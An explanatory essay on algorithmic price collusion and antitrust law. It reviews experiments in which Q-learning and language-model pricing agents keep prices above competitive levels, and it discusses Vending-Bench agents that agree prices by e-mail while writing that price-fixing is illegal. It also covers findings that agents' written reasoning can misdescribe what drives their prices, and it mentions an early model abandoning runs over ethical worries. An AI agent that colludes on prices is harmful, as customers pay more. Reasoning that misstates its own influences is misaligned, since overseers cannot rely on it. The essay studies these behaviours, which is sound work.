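A developer could not build the law into the program just by deleting a column, because charging $385 for an espresso machine is not in itself illegal, and a shop without competitors may do so freely. Any suspicious feature lies in how the prices in different rows relate to one another. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) address this relationship by subtracting a penalty from a program's profit during training, in proportion to how differently it behaves after a rival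 defects and after a rival cooperates. This substantially reduced collusion in their simulations. Their proof covers only high prices that rest on the threat of punishment, and they acknowledge that they assume, but have not established, that Q-learning programs collude in that way. Given the exception that Eschenbaum and co-authors found, a penalty on reacting to rivals may miss some of the cases that matter.

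A person can learn far more from the table than the program can. Calvano and colleagues note that authorities could subpoena a pricing algorithm and test it in a replica of the market, which they could not do with a human manager's mind. The espresso shop's head of pricing could run the same test before launch by forcing a price cut and watching what follows. If prices fell and then recovered, she would have reason to ask a lawyer, but that pattern alone would not show whether her program was punishing its rival or just returning to its usual price.

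## Pricing agents built on language models

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language-model agent can start work the day the espresso shop installs it, because its developers have already trained it and the shop only has to describe the job. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether such agents would also charge high prices. The main experiment was run around the start of 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4, and the paper's August 2026 version adds results with a much newer model.

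### Two instructions for the same job

The language-model experiments used the same two-seller market as the Q-learning experiments, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the joint monopoly price is 1.925 (about $295 and $385 for an espresso machine). In each of a run's 300 rounds, each agent received its unit cost, advice against pricing above a certain ceiling, and a record of the last 100 rounds showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote itself two notes, one of plans and one of insights, which it received with the next round's data. Neither agent was told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program. The two agents could communicate only through the prices they set.

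All the agents had the same basic instruction, to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". Half the runs used a version that repeated the point, adding that the agent should explore many strategies but "should not take actions which undermine profitability". This section calls that version the profit wording.

The other half used what can be called the undercutting wording. It also contained an instruction to explore, including "risky or aggressive options", and a reminder that a price below the competitor's "will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars. Each version had 21 runs.

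Over the last 50 rounds, both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.689, or about $338, and the sellers earned 55 per cent of the extra profit that a joint monopoly would bring. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher, and in some runs they were higher than a monopolist would choose. Total profit came close to the monopoly maximum.

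The two wordings differ in several phrases, so the comparison doesn't show which phrase mattered. Fish and colleagues did rule out the idea that only the second group knew that lower prices sell more, because agents with the profit wording gave the right answer when asked. They found that wording also mattered in auctions. Two bidders who valued an item equally kept 11.5 per cent of its value as profit when their instructions pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 per cent when the instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often.

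The head of pricing could easily write the profit wording without thinking of her competitor, or software might write it for her. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes an experiment in which software tuned the agents' instructions. The agents ended up holding prices close to the monopoly level without any agreement, and the same approach worked in markets other than the one used for the tuning. A company that lets software tune its agent's instructions for profit could therefore arrive at high prices without any human having chosen the words. The premise that no human knew is considerably more believable here than it was for Q-learning, where somebody might have had to arrange matching programs.

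### A sentence put into the agent's notes

Agents with the profit wording also wrote more about price wars. This correlation alone is weak evidence that writing about price wars raised prices, because the wording might have affected each separately. Fish and colleagues tested this with a method they call implantation. Because the market is a simulation, they could return to any round of a finished run, keep the price history, replace the agent's written plans with a sentence they chose, and have the model set its price again. The difference between the new price and the original one, averaged over many repeats, is the effect of changing the plans.

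The researchers took three sentences from the agents' own plans, each advising against price cuts that might start a price war. They put each sentence into each agent's notes in all 42 runs, at every round from 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about $8 on an espresso machine. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by almost exactly as much. The researchers had also erased the agent's insights each time, which might have moved prices by itself. But the erasure was the same in both tests and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have made the difference.

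What an agent writes in its plans therefore affects what it charges. The evidence is weaker on how much of the high price comes from fear of a price war. Eight dollars is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The implanted warnings had a larger effect on agents with the undercutting wording (0.058) than on agents with the profit wording (0.020). Fish and colleagues think this suggests that the profit wording already inclined agents to avoid price wars, even when they didn't say so. Agents that already charge more may also have less room to raise their prices. Fish and colleagues claim only that worry about price wars is a contributing factor, which seems about right.

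### A newer model, and less patient sellers

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using the profit wording with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They set the model to reason at length before answering. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79 (about $358) and the median was 1.72. The sellers took 43 per cent of the monopoly gain on average, less than with GPT-4 and the same wording but still well above the competitive outcome.

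When a GPT-4 agent with the profit wording in its instructions faced one with the undercutting wording, both charged more than the competitive price. The undercutting agent charged less than its rival and earned more. The agent with the profit wording set lower prices than it did against a copy of itself.

In theory, sellers who care less about future profit should compete harder. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding a statement to the undercutting wording that profit received sooner is always preferable. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future may have made the agents think about it more.

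Other researchers found that patient agents charge higher prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave explicit time horizons to agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Two patient agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price, a patient agent and a short-sighted one charged 10 per cent more, and two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, gave GPT-5.2 agents the profit wording but told some of them that only the current round's profit counted. Those agents also charged almost exactly the competitive price.

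The results are compatible if the strength of the instruction matters. An agent told that earlier profit is preferable still has a reason to consider later rounds, unlike one told to ignore them.

### Other models and more sellers

Given the same instructions, some models earn close to monopoly profits and others sell at a loss. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models over 300 rounds in markets where every seller used the same model. With two sellers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 98 per cent of the monopoly gain, OpenAI's GPT-5 took 56 per cent, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 took 37 per cent. Five of the six small open models earned less than the competitive profit. Adding a third seller cut the figures for the three commercial models to 36, 27 and 19 per cent. All these figures are averages over runs that varied widely, and Sonnet's three-seller figure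 comes from only six runs.

Keppo and colleagues also found that adding sellers eventually brought prices down. Three patient agents charged 36 per cent more than the competitive price, four charged 11 per cent more, and five only 3 per cent more. Surprisingly, the markup was higher with three sellers than with two, which may be partly because prices have more room to rise with three. In the market that Lee and Park used, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers and 46 per cent above it with three.

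In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, some differences between the sellers lowered the price premium much more than others. Giving one agent less data about past prices reduced the premium from 22 to 7 per cent, and pairing a language-model agent with a Q-learning program reduced it to between 2 and 8 per cent. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one left it at 21 per cent, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

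Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from competing companies, which is closer to what would happen if two shops bought their software separately. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee tried eleven combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. When all the sellers in a market used the same kind of model, those using Claude took 79 per cent of the monopoly gain, those using Gemini 72 per cent and those using DeepSeek 24 per cent.

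The GPT sellers hurt their customers without gaining anything themselves. Their average price drifted to 2.62, about $524 for an espresso machine, so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00, and in four of the 20 Gemini markets the price stayed there, so each seller in those markets earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

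Mixing models made no clear difference on average. Gemini and Claude together took 92 per cent of the gain, more than either did alone, while a market with one seller of each kind took only 2 per cent. Given the number of comparisons, most of the differences for particular mixtures could be due to chance, though the result for the fully mixed market is more solid. Lee's results on who profited are more consistent. Gemini tended to pull prices up, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with them, because they priced slightly below it and took its customers. An investigator who looked for the seller that gained most would therefore often find one that had followed a price rise rather than led it.

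### Competitive prices after 500 rounds

The clearest contrary result comes from a small test by the consultancy Keystone, reported in *Policing an Invisible Handshake*. Bagaria, Wai and colleagues used the profit wording with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. They did eight runs with each model, and each run lasted 3,000 rounds instead of 300. With o3-mini, prices fell to the competitive level within 500 to 700 rounds. With GPT-4o, they fell more slowly and in some runs never reached that level.

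| Study and model | Sellers | Rounds | Share of the monopoly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4, profit wording | 2 | 300 | Nearly all |
| Same, undercutting wording | 2 | 300 | 55% |
| Same, GPT-5.2, profit wording | 2 | 300 | 43% |
| Tran and Yu, GPT-5.2, profit wording | 2 | 100 | 27% |
| Lee and Park, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 300 | 98% |
| Same, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 300 | 37% |
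| Same, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 300 | 19% |
| Lee, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 200 | 79% |
| Bagaria and colleagues, o3-mini, profit wording | 2 | 3,000 | About none |

Bagaria and colleagues suggest that newer models and longer runs explain the difference, and that smarter models are less likely to keep prices high. The claim about smarter models looks weak, since GPT-5.2 is much more capable than o3-mini and still charged high prices. GPT-4o's results are also doubtful evidence, because it found the best price in only a third of its runs when it had no competitors. Run length is a better explanation, because a 300-round experiment would have stopped before o3-mini's prices reached the competitive level. However, most of Lee's Claude and Gemini markets settled within about 30 rounds and then barely changed, and nobody seems to have run those models for thousands of rounds.

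How much this matters to customers depends on how often the shop changes its prices. 500 to 700 rounds take about two days if the shop changes its prices every five minutes, but 16 to 23 months if it changes them once a day.

The number of sellers explains some of the differences within studies but not those between studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 37 per cent of the gain with one rival in Lee and Park's experiment and 79 per cent with three rivals in Lee's, although theory predicts a smaller share with more rivals. The most likely reason is that Lee's agents had more information. They had a table of the last 20 rounds and their own notes, while Lee and Park's saw the previous round's prices and their cumulative profit. This is a guess, because the instructions and settings also differed.

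*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by varying how the agents set prices. It used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that chose a price each round from the full price history, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, could still keep prices high. Other agents acted only every 25 rounds, when they read a summary of past results and set the probability of charging each price until the next update. When these agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. A shop might well choose the second arrangement just because it needs fewer calls to the model and is therefore cheaper.

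### Whether the agents punish a price cut

The Q-learning programs reacted sharply when a rival cut its price, whatever the reason. Fish and colleagues had only indirect evidence that GPT-4 did the same. They found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, more strongly with the profit wording than with the undercutting wording, and called this consistent with a reward-punishment strategy. But this pattern can be misleading. A seller that considers only today's profit will also lower its price somewhat when its rival does, because its best price has fallen. When Tran and Yu told an open OpenAI model to ignore future profit, it followed its rival's previous price about twice as closely as GPT-4 had.

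The researchers therefore forced price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues had done with Q-learning. At a chosen moment they copied the market and both agents. In the copy, they cut one agent's price by 10 per cent for a single round, then compared the other agent's next price with its price in the original. Suppose both agents charge $362 and one is cut to $326. A rival interested only in the current round's profit would typically lower its price by about two fifths as much, to about $348, so only a larger cut counts as punishment.

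Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested in this market without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, matching it in full. Yet only two of its eight pairs settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. These runs lasted only 100 rounds, and in two of them prices were still falling at the end. Most of the other models seemed to follow simple habits. Multiplying every price and cost by ten should make no difference to a seller who understands the market, but it changed the outcome for six of seven agents.

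Lee's data also support this. Once their markets had settled, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 per cent. These agents kept prices high mostly by not changing them. This resembles what economists call spurious collusion in Q-learning, but the cause is different. Spurious collusion occurs when an agent draws the wrong lesson from bad luck, whereas these agents started at a round number and stopped adjusting.

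It is impossible to tell from prices alone whether sellers are enforcing a cartel or just charging high prices out of habit. Tran and Yu showed this by further training a very small language model through trial and error. Some copies trained against a rival that always repeated the other seller's last price, and others against a rival that often undercut. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds charged twice their cost, or $400 for an espresso machine, and earned about the same. But when one seller was forced to cut its price, the other didn't respond if it was of the first kind, and matched the cut in full if it was of the second. Even that enforcement was fragile, since only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced a pair that made undercutting unprofitable.

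### What the agents write

These agents leave notes that the head of pricing can read, unlike agents that keep only a table of profit estimates. The notes often discuss rivals. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its answers to Tran and Yu, and one of its plans was to match a competitor's price cut immediately but not undercut it. Agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment wrote about keeping prices in a profitable range and responding to the competitor. In Lee's markets, 53 per cent of Gemini's notes and 46 per cent of Claude's contained some form of "cooperate" or "coordinate", and more than a fifth of each model's notes contained some form of "collude".

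A manager who searched the agents' notes for words such as "collude" would often misjudge which agents were colluding. DeepSeek agents used some form of "collude" in a third of their notes, and described their prices as tacit collusion even in the half of their markets where prices settled near the competitive level. The GPT agents, whose customers paid the most, used the word in one note out of a thousand.

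Lee and Park checked whether agents that expressed cooperative intentions priced cooperatively, and whether the influences the agents described were the ones that moved their prices. The Claude models did well on the first test, but Sonnet did badly on the second. In one market with three sellers, it wrote about watching every rival, but only one of the six possible links between the sellers showed up in their prices. GPT-5 described its influences most accurately and still charged high prices. Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. That conclusion is fair, but the claim in the paper's subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion" goes too far, since they also accept that a regulator could identify coordination between the Claude agents from the agents' reasoning alone.

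An agent may also have a plan in its notes that it doesn't fully follow. Tran and Yu took one of the cartel-like GPT-5.2 markets, kept the plan to match price cuts, and changed only the goal, so that only the current round's profit counted. The agent read the same plan but now responded to price cuts by lowering its own price only about as much as a seller with no interest in punishment would.

None of these studies reports agents reasoning about the law while setting prices, but none describes a search designed to find such reasoning. Lee's ten search terms were all about strategy. Lee and Park sorted the agents' reasoning into eight topics, such as price, demand and the risk of a price war. Fish and colleagues grouped every sentence in the agents' plans by meaning, which could have revealed a legal theme. But each of their 20 groups held at least 2.5 per cent of the sentences, so occasional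 remarks about antitrust could easily have been placed in a group about something else. The closest to an ethical objection came from Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model that Fish and colleagues tested as the only seller in a market, where it had no competitor to collude with. It abandoned two of its three runs, explaining in one that its advice might manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

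The models can answer some questions about the law. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude with other sellers. It answered no, and added that fixing prices with competitors is considered illegal in many jurisdictions. A head of pricing who got this answer would feel reassured, but her agent might still settle at $385. The answer could still have been true, because the agents in these pricing experiments exchanged no messages and made no deal, so the rule ChatGPT cited may not have covered anything they did.

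## When high prices without an agreement are illegal

American antitrust law generally lets a seller charge whatever customers will pay, but it forbids competitors to agree on a price. Whether the agents' conduct in the pricing experiments is legal therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as an agreement. In most of the experiments described so far, the agent's conduct is not a violation, contrary to the premise of the argument that nobody is in breach.

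### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts read those words together as requiring two or more separate parties to act in concert. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, repeated the usual descriptions of acting in concert, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

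A conscious commitment requires each seller to take on a course of action together with the others, relying on them to do the same. It needs no document and may not even need words. If the espresso shop's head of pricing keeps the popular model at $385 because she expects her competitor to match any cut within a day, she has only made a forecast. The two shops have a commitment if she keeps the price there because the competitor has let her know that it will hold its price as long as she holds hers, and she has assured it of the same.

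A plaintiff must also show that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. For most agreements, this requires a long inquiry into the market, which lawyers call the rule of reason. For price agreements between competitors, courts skip the inquiry and treat the agreement as illegal per se (in itself), whatever its effect. Charging $385 is therefore usually legal unless competitors agreed on the price, in which case it can be a felony.

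Parallel pricing alone is lawful, even when it is deliberate. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (August 2025) that a seller may watch its competitors and copy them when the market makes copying sensible. Identical prices can come from a cartel or from sellers each acting in their own interest, so courts ask for further evidence of an agreement, known as plus factors. The Third Circuit names three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the seller's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

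In a market with two sellers, the first two factors are weak evidence of an agreement. Both sellers would gain from high prices, and a seller that expects the other to match a price cut has its own reason not to make one. The plaintiff usually needs evidence that points more directly to an agreement.

### Turner and Posner

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that the law should not condemn this kind of pricing as an agreement. A shop that considers how its only competitor will react, he reasoned, is taking account of the facts it faces, as any sensible business does. Turner also saw no workable remedy. A court would have to order the shop to set its price as though its competitor would never respond, and judges would end up deciding what an espresso machine should cost. He preferred breaking up concentrated industries.

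Richard Posner, then a law professor, answered in 1969 that having one competitor doesn't force a shop to charge $385. The two shops still have to settle on a price and resist undercutting each other, as the members of any cartel do. Posner saw something close to an offer and an acceptance when one shop raised its price in the hope that the other would follow, and the other did. Because the shops choose their prices, the threat of penalties can change that choice without a judge setting a price.

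Courts have mostly sided with Turner. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, Posner himself, as a federal appeals judge, accepted that tacit collusion does not violate section 1.

Pricing software weakens Turner's point about remedies. A court cannot order a manager to forget that her competitor will react, but it could order a company to keep the competitor's prices out of its program. Such an order might achieve little, because Eschenbaum and co-authors found high prices among programs that were given only their own last price. Software also complicates Posner's comparison with offer and acceptance, which fits a GPT-5.2 agent that plans to match every price cut but hardly fits agents that start at a round number and then stop adjusting.

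### Programs that see only prices

If two shop owners each install a Q-learning program to set prices, without consulting one another, there is no agreement under current law. The owners have exchanged nothing, and the programs only adjust their tables of profit estimates. Economists dispute whether such programs really collude or merely learn badly, but the legal result is the same either way, because even a genuine reward-punishment strategy is tacit collusion, which does not count as an agreement.

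If the owners arranged the high prices together, they made an illegal agreement, and the software only carries it out. Den Boer and colleagues suspect that pricing software would not reach high prices without such an arrangement. In 2015 a man who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace pleaded guilty after agreeing on prices with competitors and writing code to keep his own prices in line with the agreement. The owners of the German petrol stations may or may not have had an agreement like this.

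The result is probably the same for two language-model agents that see only prices, although a plaintiff would have more evidence. The agents' notes may contain a plan to match price cuts, or the word "collude". But a plan that one agent writes for its own use is still only a forecast. In an e-mail in the text-message case, a T-Mobile executive called his own company's price rise collusive. The plaintiffs still lost, because people also use that word for lawful tacit collusion.

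According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the federal antitrust agencies have argued that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that accepts it, can violate section 1 even without a direct agreement among competitors. Their example of acceptance was signing up with a common software provider. Courts have not gone so far as to treat posting a high price as an invitation and matching it as acceptance, which would make ordinary price leadership a crime.

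### One vendor for all the competitors

The two federal appeals courts that have ruled on shared pricing software reached opposite results, though both considered much the same products from the same vendor, Cendyn. Lawyers picture these cases as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub, the competitors as the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors as the rim. Without that agreement, the vendor only has a separate contract with each customer.

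Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip brought the *Gibson* case against Cendyn and several hotel operators, including Caesars and Wynn. Each hotel gave Cendyn's software its own confidential prices and occupancy figures. The software also took in competitors' public prices, and it recommended room rates at least once a day. Staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn advertised that customers accepted 90 per cent of them. The hotels had signed up one by one over about a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004.

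The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the software. The trial judge dismissed that claim for lack of supporting facts, and the guests abandoned it on appeal. They kept a claim that the separate licences had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a licence is an agreement, but found that these licences did not restrain anyone in the market for hotel rooms, because every hotel remained free to reject the recommendations and undercut the others. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. The hotels may all start charging for late check-out, but they have as much reason to compete as before.

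The court said in its footnotes that its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests had not alleged. It also said that if hotels had agreed to follow the recommendations, the fact that the recommendations were optional would not be a defense. The court did not decide whether a company restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices. An AI agent that posts prices without human approval is closer to that situation than Cendyn's software was, at least when an outside vendor runs the agent.

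The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objected that the ruling exempts a practice that experts agree can raise prices. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025) reported in December. The Supreme Court declined to hear it on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

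In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels made the crucial further allegation that the software pooled every hotel's confidential, up-to-the-minute data to produce its recommendations, and that every hotel knew this. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, partly because she thought the complaint did not show any pooling, and partly because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years.

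The Third Circuit reversed her on 29 July 2026. It found the allegations of pooling sufficient and refused to make the guests explain how secret software works before they could obtain the evidence. When the hotels first bought the software mattered little, because the alleged conspiracy was that they kept delegating their pricing to it. Nobody has yet proved the allegations. At this early stage, a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they make an agreement plausible.

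Some of the guests' evidence was economic. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. Compared with 2019, they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms in 2022 and charged 25 per cent more. Casino-hotels have a special reason to fill their rooms because guests gamble, so the court thought at least some of the hotels should have cut their rates. It could think of "no other explanation" than collusion for their failure to do so.

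That claim seems too strong. Room revenue rose, so the higher rates may simply have been profitable, and a casino hotel can fear a price war as much as any other hotel. In the Las Vegas case, the guests complained that hotels had made a similar shift from filling rooms to charging more for them, and the Ninth Circuit answered that maximising profit is not anticompetitive.

The confidential data are better evidence of an agreement. A hotel acting alone has little reason to let competitors benefit from its current bookings and rates, but it gains if they do the same for it, so handing over the data suggests an exchange. A shared pool of data can also replace the conversations conspirators once needed, because each hotel can hold its price knowing where the others' prices come from. The guests alleged that each hotel understood that the others knew this too. Without that mutual awareness, a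 hotel would be forecasting what the others will do rather than making a commitment with them. Exchanging information is not illegal per se, but the Third Circuit treated it, along with the hotels' 90 per cent acceptance rate, as support for inferring an agreement.

The complaint also alleges that an executive at Cendyn, the vendor, publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and that the company led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars. GPT-4 agents in the pricing experiments wrote similar advice in their own notes, but in Atlantic City the advice allegedly came from a supplier that competing hotels shared.

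The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that sided with the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same formula in a spreadsheet would now be conspirators. The court took the warning seriously but thought the comparison didn't apply, because each station would run its spreadsheet separately. It preferred a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC): if it would be wrong for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and tell them all what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm too.

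The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had an agreement, so Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* describes the Atlantic City ruling as the first appeals court ruling to address such a claim directly. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees a consensus emerging that these claims can survive only if the complaint alleges pooled confidential data. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, thought the decision might lead to Supreme Court review. Nobody seems to have petitioned the Court by early December 2026. The usual ninety-day limit ran out on 27 October, though a justice can extend it.

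Two espresso shops that license pricing agents from the same AI company are therefore in the same position as the Las Vegas hotels, as long as their confidential data stay separate. If the company gives both agents the private sales figures of both shops, and both shops know it, they are in the same position as the Atlantic City hotels. A court could then find an agreement between the shops, with the company as the hub.

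But if the vendor pools the data without telling either shop, neither has consciously committed itself to anything, so the shops may not have violated section 1. If they haven't, their ignorance doesn't create a liability gap, because there is no violation for anyone to answer for.

### A price fixed by message

The espresso shop's agent went further and settled the $400 minimum with the competitor's agent by message. The messages contain a proposal, an acceptance and mutual assurances. No American court seems to have ruled on such messages between AI agents, so their legal status has to be worked out from general principles.

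The Sherman Act applies to persons, a term that includes corporations but not computer programs, so the parties to the agreement would have to be the two companies rather than their agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can already form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. If the shop's agent can commit the shop to buying 500 espresso machines, it is hard to see why the agent's deal on prices should not also count as the shop's.

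A civil court would probably find an agreement between the two companies. Their best reply is that nobody at either shop consciously committed to anything, and that lawmakers wrote the electronic contracts rule to make ordinary sales enforceable, not to define conspiracies. But courts use the phrase about conscious commitment mainly to tell joint action from independent action, and the messages leave little doubt that this was joint action.

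A criminal conviction is harder to predict. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a criminal antitrust offence requires intent. The head of pricing never saw the messages and has not personally agreed to anything.

### Rules that reach further

The FTC can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but courts have kept this power narrow. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against makers of a petrol additive who had separately adopted practices that made parallel pricing easier. The court required evidence that the makers had an anticompetitive purpose, or at least that they had no independent business reason for the practices. A company that installs a pricing agent to save labour has an independent business reason for doing so.

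California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any pricing method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or confidential. It forbids using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and forbids coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. It also lets plaintiffs start a case without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. The ban on coercion requires no agreement between competitors, and a plaintiff might try to apply it to a vendor like Cendyn, which allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices. The conspiracy provision still requires an agreement, so the statute does not outlaw high prices that two independent agents reach by watching each other.

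New York went further, but only for housing. Section 340-b of its General Business Law covers software that gathers data from several landlords and then recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations counts as a party to an unlawful agreement, so the state does not have to prove a separate understanding among the landlords. Recklessness is a lower standard than the conscious commitment that federal law requires. The law took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025).

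RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords, challenged the New York law on free-speech grounds in November 2025, arguing that the state was restricting lawful advice and analysis (Foley & Lardner, *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules*, 2025). The state's attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not protected speech (MLex, *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge*, 2026). By early November 2026, a federal court had blocked part of the law (PYMNTS, *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate*, 2026). The free-speech argument may be weaker for an agent that sets the price itself, since it gives no advice to a human reader.

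European Union law prohibits agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without making an agreement. This prohibition is broader than the American one, but it normally requires some direct or indirect contact between the companies. Companies are allowed to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only when nothing else plausibly explains them. Pricing by two agents that see only prices is therefore probably as lawful in the EU as in the United States.

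Staying silent after receiving a message carries more legal risk in Europe. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system used the system to notify travel agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent. The Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that an agency had colluded if it knew of the notice and did not distance itself from it, even though the agencies had never spoken to one another. Sending the notice did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it.

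Another case from that year, *VM Remonts*, concerned a company whose outside adviser had coordinated competing bids for a public contract. The court held that the company was liable if it controlled the adviser, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and was prepared to accept the risk. The last ground could cover a company that launches an agent knowing that the agent may form a cartel. How Delaware law treats that state of mind is unsettled. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the company's control, so a company cannot escape liability by blaming its software.

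The Commission's guidelines on exclusionary abuses cover dominant companies that shut competitors out. Two shops that both charge $385 are not shutting anyone out, and their high prices may even attract new competitors.

### Which experiments show a violation

| Situation | Agreement under section 1 | Parties to it | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent Q-learning programs | No | None | Probably lawful |
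| Two language-model agents that see only prices | Probably not | None | Probably lawful |
| One vendor, confidential data kept apart | Not without further evidence | None | Depends on what the vendor tells its customers |
| One vendor, confidential data knowingly pooled | Plausible, according to the Third Circuit | The competitors, through the vendor | Probably a concerted practice |
| Agents that fix a price by message | Probably, though untested | The two companies | Probably a violation |

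Calvano and colleagues found high prices with Q-learning, and Fish and colleagues and others found them with language models. These prices are harmful but most likely lawful. A customer who pays $385 for a machine that would cost $295 under competition has no claim under section 1. Even a director who reads every log, understands why the price is high and leaves the agent running has not knowingly caused the company to break the law, because the company has not broken it.

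If agents in an experiment can write to one another and settle on a price, a court would probably find a violation. A lawyer advising the espresso shop would therefore want the message channel removed, although the experiments without messages suggest that the price might stay high anyway. The agreement requirement applies to this part of antitrust law, not to corporate crime in general. A single agent can break the law on its own by trading on inside information, for example.

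## Language-model agents that say an act is illegal and do it anyway

In the pricing experiments with language models, the sellers could not write to one another, and no study reported an agent weighing the law before it set a price. Agents do both in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language-model agent runs a vending machine business for a year. In extracts published by Andon Labs, the AI-testing company that built the simulation, some agents agree on prices by e-mail, which a court would probably treat as a violation if real companies did it. Some also write, before or while doing so, that price-fixing is illegal. The premise that the agent knows nothing is therefore harder to accept here than it was for a table of profit estimates, although writing that price-fixing is illegal may not amount to knowing it.

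### A vending machine and an e-mail account

Andon Labs described the set-up in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference site. The agent can send and read e-mail, search the internet, pay suppliers, restock the machine and set its prices. Other software simulates the replies and the purchases. The agent's score is its money balance after 365 simulated days. Andon Labs tries to create incentives for misbehaviour without forcing the agent into it.

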